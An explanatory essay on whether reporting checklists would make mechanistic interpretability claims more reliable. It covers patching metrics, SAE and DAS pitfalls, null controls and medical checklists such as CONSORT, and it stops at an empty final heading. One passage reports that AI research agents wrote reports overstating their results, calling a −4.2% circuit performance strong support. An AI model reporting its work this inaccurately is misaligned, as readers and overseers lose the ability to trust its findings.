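# Would Mandatory Reporting Checklists Make Interpretability Research More Reliable?

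## What reporting checklists and mechanistic claims are

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. A reporting checklist is a form on which researchers state whether, and where, their paper gives each of an agreed set of details about the work. Medicine has had such checklists since the 1990s. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that interpretability has no widely enforced standard for auditing its experiments. In *Position* (2026), Lin and Liu want the main machine-learning conferences to add questions about causal claims to the checklists that authors already complete at submission. The motive is that some prominent interpretability findings have failed later tests. Whether a checklist could have helped depends on what researchers claim in such findings and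 how they support those claims.

### Claims about the inside of a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position. The numbers these components produce for a given text are called activations. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

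A mechanistic claim is a claim that a particular internal part or process of a model causes a particular behaviour. In one much-studied case, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers attributed this to a group of attention heads, including "name movers" that copy the name they attend to into the output. A subset of a model's components said to carry out one behaviour is called a circuit. Researchers usually support mechanistic claims with some mix of probing, ablation, activation patching and sparse autoencoders.

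In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the activations probably contain that information, but later layers may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a sufficiently flexible classifier can score well by exploiting noise. They don't count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability.

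Ablation goes further by intervening in the model. The researcher replaces a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over a dataset, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. But activations encode many things at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", where the activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Ablating them could spoil the answer by removing any of this information.

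Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", only the landmark differs, so a change in the output suggests that the copied values come from components that process the landmark.

Another difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. To address this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The label is a hypothesis until someone turns the feature up or down and checks that the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

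### The patching score

Patching produces the number that readers of this literature meet most often, so it is worth working through once. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The clean run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is Paris. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in", for which it is Rome. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activations restored from the clean run. In each run the researcher records the logit difference (LD), which is the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome, and then computes

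$$\text{restoration} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 4.0, and patching this one component recovers 3.0 of it, so the score is 0.75. The score would be 0 if patching had no effect and 1 if it fully restored the clean result.

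The same three runs can yield a different figure if the effect is measured by probability. If Paris and Rome were the only possible answers, those logit differences would put the probability of Paris at 95% in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted run and 88% in the patched run, so patching would restore about 90% of the gap. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one needs to know which it is. The result can also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda found that adding random noise, instead of swapping in another landmark or name, could change which components looked important.

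The formula is also unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar outputs, because the denominator is then close to zero. Barez and colleagues note that scores can be far above 1 or below 0. Some researchers drop such cases. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) applies a filter of this kind, and in one test on Qwen2.5-7B it kept 229 of 256 prompt pairs. The rule is sensible, but readers can only judge it if the paper states it.

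The direction of the copying also matters. Moving clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while moving corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why the two tests can give different results. If a component C responds when either A or B is active, corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still activates C, so A looks irrelevant. If C instead needs both A and B, restoring A alone changes nothing, and A again looks irrelevant. Real models contain the first arrangement. In the John-and-Mary circuit, for example, backup heads take over when a researcher disables a name mover.

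To test a whole circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Faithfulness is rarely perfect, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

### What "reliable" can mean

Calling the 75% figure reliable could mean that a second run produces the same figure, that a new experiment produces a consistent result, or that the figure supports the causal explanation given for it. The first two meanings have standard terms, although disciplines use them in contradictory ways. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting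 consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data.

In the Eiffel Tower example, another team reproduces the finding if it runs the original code on the original prompts and gets 0.75. It replicates the finding if it writes new prompts about other landmarks, perhaps with its own implementation of the method, and the same component again restores a similar share. Deciding whether the shares are similar enough takes judgement, and the National Academies' committee treats replication as a matter of degree. The committee adds that a failure to replicate can be informative, since it may reveal an unknown source of variation. This could happen with patching, because its results hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

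Even if every team that tries gets 0.75, it would not follow that this component retrieves the location of the Eiffel Tower when the model runs normally. That conclusion needs what Lin and Liu call identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for an experiment's result to support the causal claim drawn from it. They list three for patching: the components under study must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant, and the metric must capture the behaviour in question. If the second assumption fails, 0.75 is still a correct measurement of the patched model, but it is misleading about how the unpatched model works.

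Lin and Liu summarize this as "Validation is not identification". They take the underlying practice from econometrics, where researchers who claim that one thing caused another are expected to state the assumptions under which the claim holds. The distinction matters for any checklist because shared code helps with reproducibility and a full description of the method helps with replication, but repeated studies that rest on the same false assumption will all give the same wrong answer.

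### Reporting guidelines in medicine

Medical researchers developed reporting guidelines because papers were leaving out facts that readers needed to judge the study. A reporting guideline is an agreed list of what a paper of a given kind should state. Shamseer, Stevens and colleagues (2012), in *Does journal endorsement of reporting guidelines influence the completeness of reporting*, count a document as a reporting guideline only if its developers explain how they drew it up and how they reached consensus. The EQUATOR Network, an international body that catalogues these guidelines, had 191 of them in October 2011. By January 2024 it linked to 606, according to Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert (2024), in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research*.

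The best-known reporting checklist is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials, in which chance determines who receives which treatment. It dates from 1996, and its developers revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial. Item 3 covers where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Item 10 covers important changes made after the trial began and the reasons for them, including any outcomes or analyses that the researchers had not specified in advance. Another item covers how they handled missing data. The paper opens with a remark by the statistician Douglas Altman that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

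To choose those 30 items, the developers reviewed the literature, put possible changes to 317 people in the first round of a three-round survey, and discussed the results with 30 invited experts at a two-day meeting. They added seven items, rewrote three and deleted one. A companion document explains the reason for each item and gives published examples of good practice.

ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) is the equivalent checklist for experiments on live animals. Britain's National Centre for the Replacement, Refinement and Reduction of Animals in Research published it in 2010. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) divided its 21 items into an "Essential 10" and a "Recommended Set", so that journals without the staff to verify everything could start with the items that matter most for judging a result.

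ARRIVE requires authors to state whether they assigned animals to groups at random, but it does not require them to have done so. Authors who write "We did not randomise" have met the requirement. If they set no rules for excluding animals, they must say that too. Because a reporting guideline governs disclosure, it can improve the research itself only indirectly, either because authors dislike writing such a sentence or because somebody reads it and objects.

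### Endorsement, required forms and checks

Journals vary widely in how strictly they apply these documents. The weakest policy is endorsement, in which a journal only recommends the guideline in its instructions to authors. A stronger policy requires authors to submit a completed checklist with the manuscript. A compliance check is stronger still, because someone other than the authors, usually an editor or a reviewer, compares the completed checklist with the paper. "The journal uses CONSORT" can describe any of these policies, and Wang and colleagues complain that the research literature has no standard terms for them either.

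Endorsement is by far the most common approach. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 193 surgical journals from 2012–13 in which 73 mentioned a reporting guideline and only 10 of those required authors to use one. Endorsing a guideline takes journals little effort, but it doesn't guarantee high adherence, meaning the share of required items that a paper reports. More than a thousand journals had endorsed ARRIVE by 2020, yet Percie du Sert and colleagues report that only 30–40% of sampled animal papers gave details of randomisation, about 20% covered blinding (who knew which animals had received which treatment), and fewer than 10% justified the sample size.

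CONSORT's record is more encouraging. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items than journals that did not. They say this cannot prove that endorsement caused the difference. Careful journals may be more likely to endorse a guideline.

### What has to go right

For a checklist to catch a flawed mechanistic claim, three things have to happen in sequence. The flaw must be of a kind that disclosure can reveal. An unreported rule for dropping prompt pairs qualifies; a backup head that nobody has discovered does not, since the authors cannot disclose what they don't know. Next, the authors must answer the relevant item accurately. Finally, someone must act on the answer, whether that is a reviewer who demands another experiment, an editor who has the claim toned down or a reader who trusts it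 less. As a rough product,

$$\text{share of flawed claims caught} = d \times a \times r$$

Here *d* is the share of flawed claims whose flaw disclosure could reveal, *a* is the share of those on which the authors answer accurately, and *r* is the share of those accurate answers that lead someone to act. With invented values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the checklist catches 15% of flawed claims. If every answer were accurate, it would still catch only 25%. If nobody reads the forms, *r* is zero and the checklist catches nothing, however well its items are drafted. Percie du Sert and colleagues partly attribute ARRIVE's disappointing record to weak enforcement, and cite a randomised trial in which asking authors for the form, without journal staff checking it further, did not improve reporting.

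The product is an aid to reasoning rather than an empirical law. Its terms are unlikely to be independent, because authors who expect a check will probably answer more carefully, so raising *r* may also raise *a*. The product also leaves out the errors a checklist prevents. Shamseer and colleagues compare reporting checklists with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, whose introduction was associated with a 47% fall in deaths after surgery. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to reporting forms, since a surgical team goes through its list while it can still avoid the mistake, whereas authors tend to see a journal's form after the experiments are over. Authors who saw the items while planning might run the missing control and never make the flawed claim.

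The formula also has no term for harm. Lin and Liu concede that authors could fill a required section on assumptions with boilerplate. That would be box-ticking, which means completing the form without changing the paper or the research. Lan and colleagues worry that passing a checklist may create a false sense of rigour, and a flawed claim could well win more trust with a completed form attached than without one.

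## How interpretability findings fail and which failures disclosure would reveal

Researchers have exposed most of the known failures in interpretability by repeating an experiment with one thing changed, such as the ablation method, the size of the autoencoder or the dataset. These failures help estimate *d*, the share of flawed claims that disclosure could reveal as flawed. Some papers left out a detail that changes how a reader should interpret the result. In other cases, researchers had nothing to disclose because they never ran a control that would have exposed the problem. Some inferences fail even with full disclosure because several mechanisms fit the same data.

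### Circuit scores that depend on the ablation method

When researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness, they can set the components outside it to zero, to their average over a dataset, or to their values on another prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes to this procedure. They conclude that a published score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

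One common definition of the score appears in Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, which introduces a shared benchmark for interpretability methods:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the full model, *C* is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty model, with every component ablated. In an invented example, the full model's logit difference is 4.0. With zeros as replacement values, the circuit gives 3.0 and the empty model gives 0, so the score is 75%. With averages, the same circuit gives 2.5 and the empty model gives 1.0, so the score is 50%.

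The choice of replacement values can also change what an experiment measures. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the values in the John-and-Mary task come from a prompt with a randomly chosen name, the circuit only has to favour the right name over a random one, which isn't the same as producing the right name. They also found that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want a circuit that performs the task well and consider a score above 1 good, while others want a circuit that matches the model, including the components that hurt its performance, and consider a score above 1 an error.

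Readers can interpret any of these figures if they know the ablation method, the source of the replacement values and the definition of the score. The authors always know all three and can state them in a sentence or two. Disclosure will stop readers from comparing a 75% in one paper directly with a 50% in another, though it won't make the two figures comparable.

### Directions that the model does not normally use

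Activation patching often copies only the value of a component's activations along one direction in activation space. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training it until patching along it changes the model's output in the desired way. When the patch works on new prompts, researchers tend to infer that the model stores the concept they are studying along that direction.

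*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) tested this inference on the John-and-Mary task, which GPT-2 small solves using a signal about which name comes first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send this signal to the name movers in later layers. DAS found a direction in the layer 8 multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that seemed to carry the signal. Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP layer, which includes that direction, raised the preference by 8%.

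They explain the discrepancy by splitting the direction into two parts. The first varies with the order of the names but has no effect through the later weights. The second could change the output, but it barely varies between prompts, so it normally has no effect. Patching along the combined direction transfers the variation from the first part to the second.

One example in the paper is a toy network that turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. Normally, only the third value carries the signal to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches from a run with input 5 along the diagonal between the first and second values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, even though the third value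 is still 1.

To test for this in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that later weights ignore, and the direction's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They did the same with a direction in the residual stream, the running total through which layers pass information to one another, and its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They regard this second direction as genuine. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers. In a larger model, GPT2-XL, patching similar directions changed the facts the model recalled, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, while patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

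Lin and Liu overstate this work when they present it as exposing a failure in the original John-and-Mary study. Makelov and colleagues use the original circuit as their benchmark, and they distrust the MLP direction partly because the MLP hardly contributes to that circuit.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of DAS, disputes the word "illusion". It applies the removal test to the toy network's third hidden value, which both sides accept is what really carries the signal. Removing the part that later weights ignore leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. The test would therefore reject a correct answer. Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure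 to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so a shift of nearly half from one of them is large. The objection to the removal test is sound, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole layer had the opposite effect.

Later work found that the problem is broader. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the activations produced by three common methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoders, and found that all three push the model into states it does not reach naturally. Whether a given divergence matters depends on the claim, but they consider it harmless when the later layers ignore the difference and harmful when it activates hidden pathways.

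Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, then examined why trained directions often have larger effects than the whole state that contains them. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In one small model that completed a movie review, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire input did. The rest of the state must therefore have moved the answer in the opposite direction by roughly twice the effect of replacing the input. Standard DAS training keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the true effect, most of the excess disappeared, a result that held across fourteen models.

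Their remedy could be a checklist item requiring authors who report the effect of a learned direction to also report the effect of copying the whole state at the same place (whole-state patching), which takes at most five runs of the model per test pair. But the checklist would also have to require authors to compare the two effects. CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, already listed whole-state patching as a baseline, and DAS typically scored two to three times as high. CausalGym's creators took the high scores as a sign that DAS finds the most effective features.

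Some researchers have started to address the problem unprompted. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) includes a section arguing that its patching should be safe because its search does not maximise the patching effect, and because it patches in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

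A team of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found that the standard analysis of the time detected relevant brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI. Probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a method explains such a network as convincingly as a trained one, its explanation of the trained network isn't evidence about what training produced.

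The obvious remedy is a null control, in which the researcher repeats the analysis where it should fail. Lan and colleagues already list skipping such tests, with random models or scrambled labels, among the field's common pitfalls. Several papers from 2026 show that conclusions can depend heavily on the choice of null control.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the damage from ablating selected attention heads with the damage from ablating randomly drawn heads (1,000 draws) and heads matched by layer. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, ablating the selected heads did significantly more damage than ablating either control set (p = 0.001), which supported the claim.

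*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested claims about how models explain their own behaviour, and the claims mostly failed its controls. One control replaced the proposed direction with a random direction of matching geometry. A stricter one used shuffled labels to measure how large an effect the procedure can produce when there is nothing real to find. The proposed direction had a larger and more reproducible effect in Llama-3.2-3B than in two Qwen models, but even there it failed the shuffled-label control. The study concludes that the matched random direction is not a sufficient test. Using it would still satisfy a checklist whose only question was "Did you run a control?"

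Running a control also does no good if nobody takes account of the result. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) examines interpretability reports written by AI research agents. One report claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Another said its results "strongly" supported a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. Both reports disclosed these numbers, so catching the errors required no further disclosure, only a compliance check or an attentive reviewer to compare the numbers with the conclusions.

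### Findings that hold for one dataset or one model

A circuit found in one model on one dataset may be specific to that model or dataset, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists poor generalisation and high variance among the field's weaknesses. How serious this is depends on which part of the claim is supposed to generalise.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied "1-back" heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. Trott compared the nine released training runs, each from a different random starting point, for each of four small Pythia model sizes. Strong 1-back attention emerged at about the same time in all of the runs, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but the heads' positions varied much more. The claim that Pythia models acquire such heads early in training would therefore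 hold across runs, but a claim that a particular head in a particular layer fills this role might not.

Repeating experiments on a second dataset can also reveal that a finding doesn't generalize. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the Mamba-2 architecture, registered its main predictions before running the experiments, then repeated 102 of the conditions on a second text collection. Of those conditions, 32 concerned an apparent finding, a symmetrical pattern involving line breaks, which the paper downgraded to a property of the first dataset after the repeat. Without the second dataset, the paper could have described the first one in full and still made a general claim that was wrong.

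A finding can also fail to transfer because the second model is worse at the task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that one of its GPT-2 examples did not replicate in DistilGPT2. The example depended on near-perfect performance at a copying task, and DistilGPT2 reached only 90% accuracy. Readers need to know the model's accuracy on the task to distinguish this kind of failure from evidence against the proposed mechanism.

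### Features that depend on the size of the autoencoder

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that a large enough sparse autoencoder might recover a model's "true features". If so, two autoencoders of different sizes should mostly find the same features, though the larger one might split some more finely. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight autoencoders of GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 features.

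Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so the researchers measured how closely two features match by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a similarity above 0.7 as a match. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no match in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". This is somewhat more than the "approximately one-third" that Lin and Liu give for this study. Features without a match tended to improve the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction when the researchers inserted them, which suggests they capture information it had missed. Autoencoders of the same size matched on 94% of their features, so most of the disagreement comes from size rather than chance differences in training.

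An autoencoder's size also affects what its features mean. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one and found that many features break down into simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts including science, famous people and Germany. The training objective rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so a large one can score better by merging "blue" and "square" into "blue square", even if the model represents them separately.

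A researcher using the small autoencoder might therefore report that "scientist" and "German" features drive a behaviour, while one using the large autoencoder might report an "Einstein" feature. Leask and colleagues found no size that gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants a useful tool, but choosing a size this way weakens any claim that the features are the model's own units of computation.

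### Rival explanations of the same behaviour

The same difficulty arises with whole algorithms. Small networks can learn to multiply in a group, a set of operations in which combining any two gives another operation in the set. For example, one shuffle of five cards followed by another is equivalent to some single shuffle, and the network has to predict which. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that such networks represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that they rely on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

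Both papers passed peer review. According to Lan and colleagues, a third study later showed that each was partly right and that differences in method had ruled out a direct comparison. That study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), identified a circuit that the earlier papers had not described. The researchers supported their explanation with compact proofs, which use a proposed mechanism to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. This is a stricter test than a patching score, but so far it suits only very small networks.

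The group-multiplication dispute ended well because the two accounts turned out to be compatible, but competing accounts need not be. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's criteria pick out a single explanation of a given behaviour. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would settle its value. According to Lan and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that mechanistic explanations may not be identifiable, because several circuits or algorithms can match the same behaviour equally well.

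The toy network shows how this can happen. In the original description, the third hidden value carries the signal and the diagonal between the first two is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the diagonal the carrier and the other two coordinates the ignored and dormant pair. Both descriptions give the right output for every input, so a researcher needs a reason to treat the original coordinates as special before preferring one. In a real model, the boundaries between attention heads and MLP layers may be such a reason, since these components seem to do different jobs. But that is an assumption, and no patching result proves it.

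More flexible methods make the problem worse. Sutter and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Grant and colleagues, argue that a powerful enough non-linear mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can match almost any algorithm to a network. As a pragmatic response, Méloux and colleagues consider no longer requiring a unique explanation and asking only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or help to control it. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* cautions in its title that the circuit it reports may not be the only one.

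### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by why the original claim was unreliable. "Rival explanations" means that the inference fails even with full disclosure.

| Case | Later test | Reason | What a checklist could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit scores (Miller and colleagues) | Scores changed with the ablation method | Omitted detail | Reveal it directly |
| Learned directions (Makelov and colleagues; Tanyel and Ayvaz) | Patching the whole layer or state gave a different effect | Missing control | Prompt the comparison |
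| Random networks (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*) | Methods explained untrained networks | Missing control | Prompt a specific null control |
| Line-break pattern (*A Circuit, Not The Circuit*) | The pattern held in only one dataset | Missing control, which the researchers then ran | Prompt a second dataset |
| Autoencoder features (Leask and colleagues) | 43% of features had no match in a smaller autoencoder | Rival explanations | Expose the dependence on size, but not settle which features are right |
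| Group multiplication (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues) | A third analysis reconciled two accounts | Rival explanations | Little beyond more cautious wording |
| Non-unique circuits (Méloux and colleagues) | Several explanations can match one behaviour | Rival explanations | Little beyond more cautious wording |

Several of these judgments are open to dispute. Lin and Liu treat the learned directions as a case of undisclosed assumptions, since a patching study assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. The assumption belongs in the paper, but stating it would not have revealed that it was false, as patching the whole layer did. Someone could also object that the case involves rival explanations, since the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admit they can't exclude this, but they think it unlikely because their argument predicts such a pair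 in every MLP layer between two communicating components, whatever the layer's weights. The control makes one explanation much less plausible than the other, and controls usually can't do more than that.

If the claim were narrow, such as that one feature influences one behaviour, the autoencoder case would belong under missing controls, because training a second autoencoder is an ordinary experiment. But Bricken and colleagues were trying to find a model's true features. A second autoencoder of a different size can show that the list of features depends on size, but not which list is correct.

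The judgment about group multiplication is the least certain. If differences in method made the two accounts incomparable, a fuller description of the methods might have alerted readers to this sooner. But it could not have revealed the missing structure, which neither team had reported.

A checklist therefore directly fixes only omitted details. If a control is missing, an honest author would answer "We did not run this", which by itself leaves the claim as weak as before. The question helps if authors run the control to avoid giving that answer, or if a reviewer insists on it. How often that happens will depend partly on the work and compute required. Patching the whole state takes little extra of either once the prompts and code exist, but training a language model nine times is beyond most academic groups, who would have to rely on existing model families such as Pythia.

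When several explanations fit the same data, a checklist can do little more than make authors claim less. It could ask them to write "a circuit that reproduces this behaviour" instead of "the circuit that causes it", and to list the other explanations they considered. This would be useful, particularly to readers who might act on the claim, but the explanation could still be wrong.

These cases can't provide an estimate of *d*. They are prominent because someone ran a new experiment with a striking result, and few researchers would write a paper just to point out that another paper didn't report its ablation method. Omitted details probably account for a larger share of everyday failures than of famous ones.

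### Benchmarks with known answers

A different remedy is to test the methods on models whose circuits are already known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform the John-and-Mary task using a circuit they had specified in advance. A circuit-finding method ranks the model's connections by importance, and their benchmark measures how well the ranking separates the circuit's connections from the rest. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5. Rival explanations are much less of a problem because the researchers built the mechanism.

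The rest of MIB uses four ordinary language models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B. Nobody knows their true circuits, so MIB standardises the comparison with fixed pairs of prompts, common metrics and a private test set. This removes much of the freedom that makes faithfulness scores hard to compare. DAS did best at locating specific concepts, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

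A benchmark of this kind can save work that a checklist would require of every author. If a method fails to recover a circuit that testers planted, users have reason to doubt it before they start. Success is harder to interpret, because a circuit deliberately trained into a small model may be tidier than any in a large one, and a method that finds it may still miss circuits in a large model. High scores on the ordinary models are also ambiguous. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that a method that beats DAS in a competition based on MIB may be better at locating the concept, or may simply push the output further than the model itself would.

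## What a checklist for mechanistic claims would ask

The easiest checklist items to write concern choices that authors have already made. Sheng and Fu (2026) show how much one such choice can matter in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared the attention heads in circuits from an ordinary model and from a version with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two top-ten lists of heads overlapped heavily when they used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores, but far less when they broke ties at random. A paper that reported only the first result would appear to have found a shared mechanism.

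Sheng and Fu want authors to state which version of the circuit they report, how they extracted it and with what threshold, how they scored components and broke ties, and what random baseline they used. They also want authors to state at what level they compared circuits and which negative controls they ran. Most of this information is already in the authors' code, but none of it establishes that the circuit causes the behaviour. Other proposals try to cover that as well.

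### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose five requirements:

1. The abstract states whether the paper claims causation or only association. Wording that readers could take either way is not acceptable.
2. If the claim is causal, the authors name the identification strategy that supports it, such as activation patching under certain assumptions.
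3. A numbered section lists the identification assumptions. For each one, the authors give its content, their reasons for finding it plausible and the evidence for it.
4. For each core assumption, the authors provide a test that could show it to be false, an analysis of how the conclusions change if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

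The fourth requirement is different in the paper's opening, where authors must test or stress at least one core assumption. The full protocol requires them to address every core assumption, but they can do this without testing any, by stating what would count against each one. A mandatory form would have to use one version.

Lin and Liu provide templates for four families of methods. The template for sparse autoencoders, for example, covers the assumptions that the learned features are the model's own, that they don't break down into simpler ones, that each stands for one concept, and that together they include everything causally relevant. Leask and colleagues' results contradict the first two. Templates make the section quick to write but also encourage boilerplate.

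Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a shorter form with seven items, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association (does A go with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is the counterfactual (in this case, would B have been different if A had been?). Authors state what they measured, place both their method and their claim on the ladder, and check that the claim is no higher than the method. If it is higher, they must add experiments or weaken the wording. They also state which alternative explanations they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

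### Audits of existing papers

Lin and Liu chose ten papers from four lines of interpretability research to show that disclosure is rare, and a single coder searched the main text of each. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, although three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five relied on a validation score, such as faithfulness, instead of an argument that the evidence identifies the cause, and three did so in part. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

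Two coders then worked independently through 30 papers, using only the title, abstract, line of research, venue and year. Again they recorded no dedicated section. Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements using both a stricter and a more permissive rule for counting a substitution. Under the stricter rule, 19 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of identification assumptions, and under the more permissive rule, 26 did. The stricter count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute this difference partly to published warnings about patching.

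These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and they acknowledge that the results can't estimate how common the problem is. The zero out of 30 is even weaker evidence, because coders who see only an abstract can't find a section in the main text. Only the ten-paper audit can show whether such sections exist. Its result is believable, since no major venue has asked for such a section, but it comes from one coder.

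The coders also disagreed often. Two people who label papers at random will sometimes agree, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers, with a kappa of 0.26. Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement on about 42%, so their agreement exceeded chance by only 15 of a possible 58 percentage points. They differed over whether informal remarks about limitations count as partial disclosure. Another coder labelled the same 30 papers, and the kappa between that coder's labels and the settled ones was only 0.08 for disclosure of assumptions.

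### Intervals and baselines

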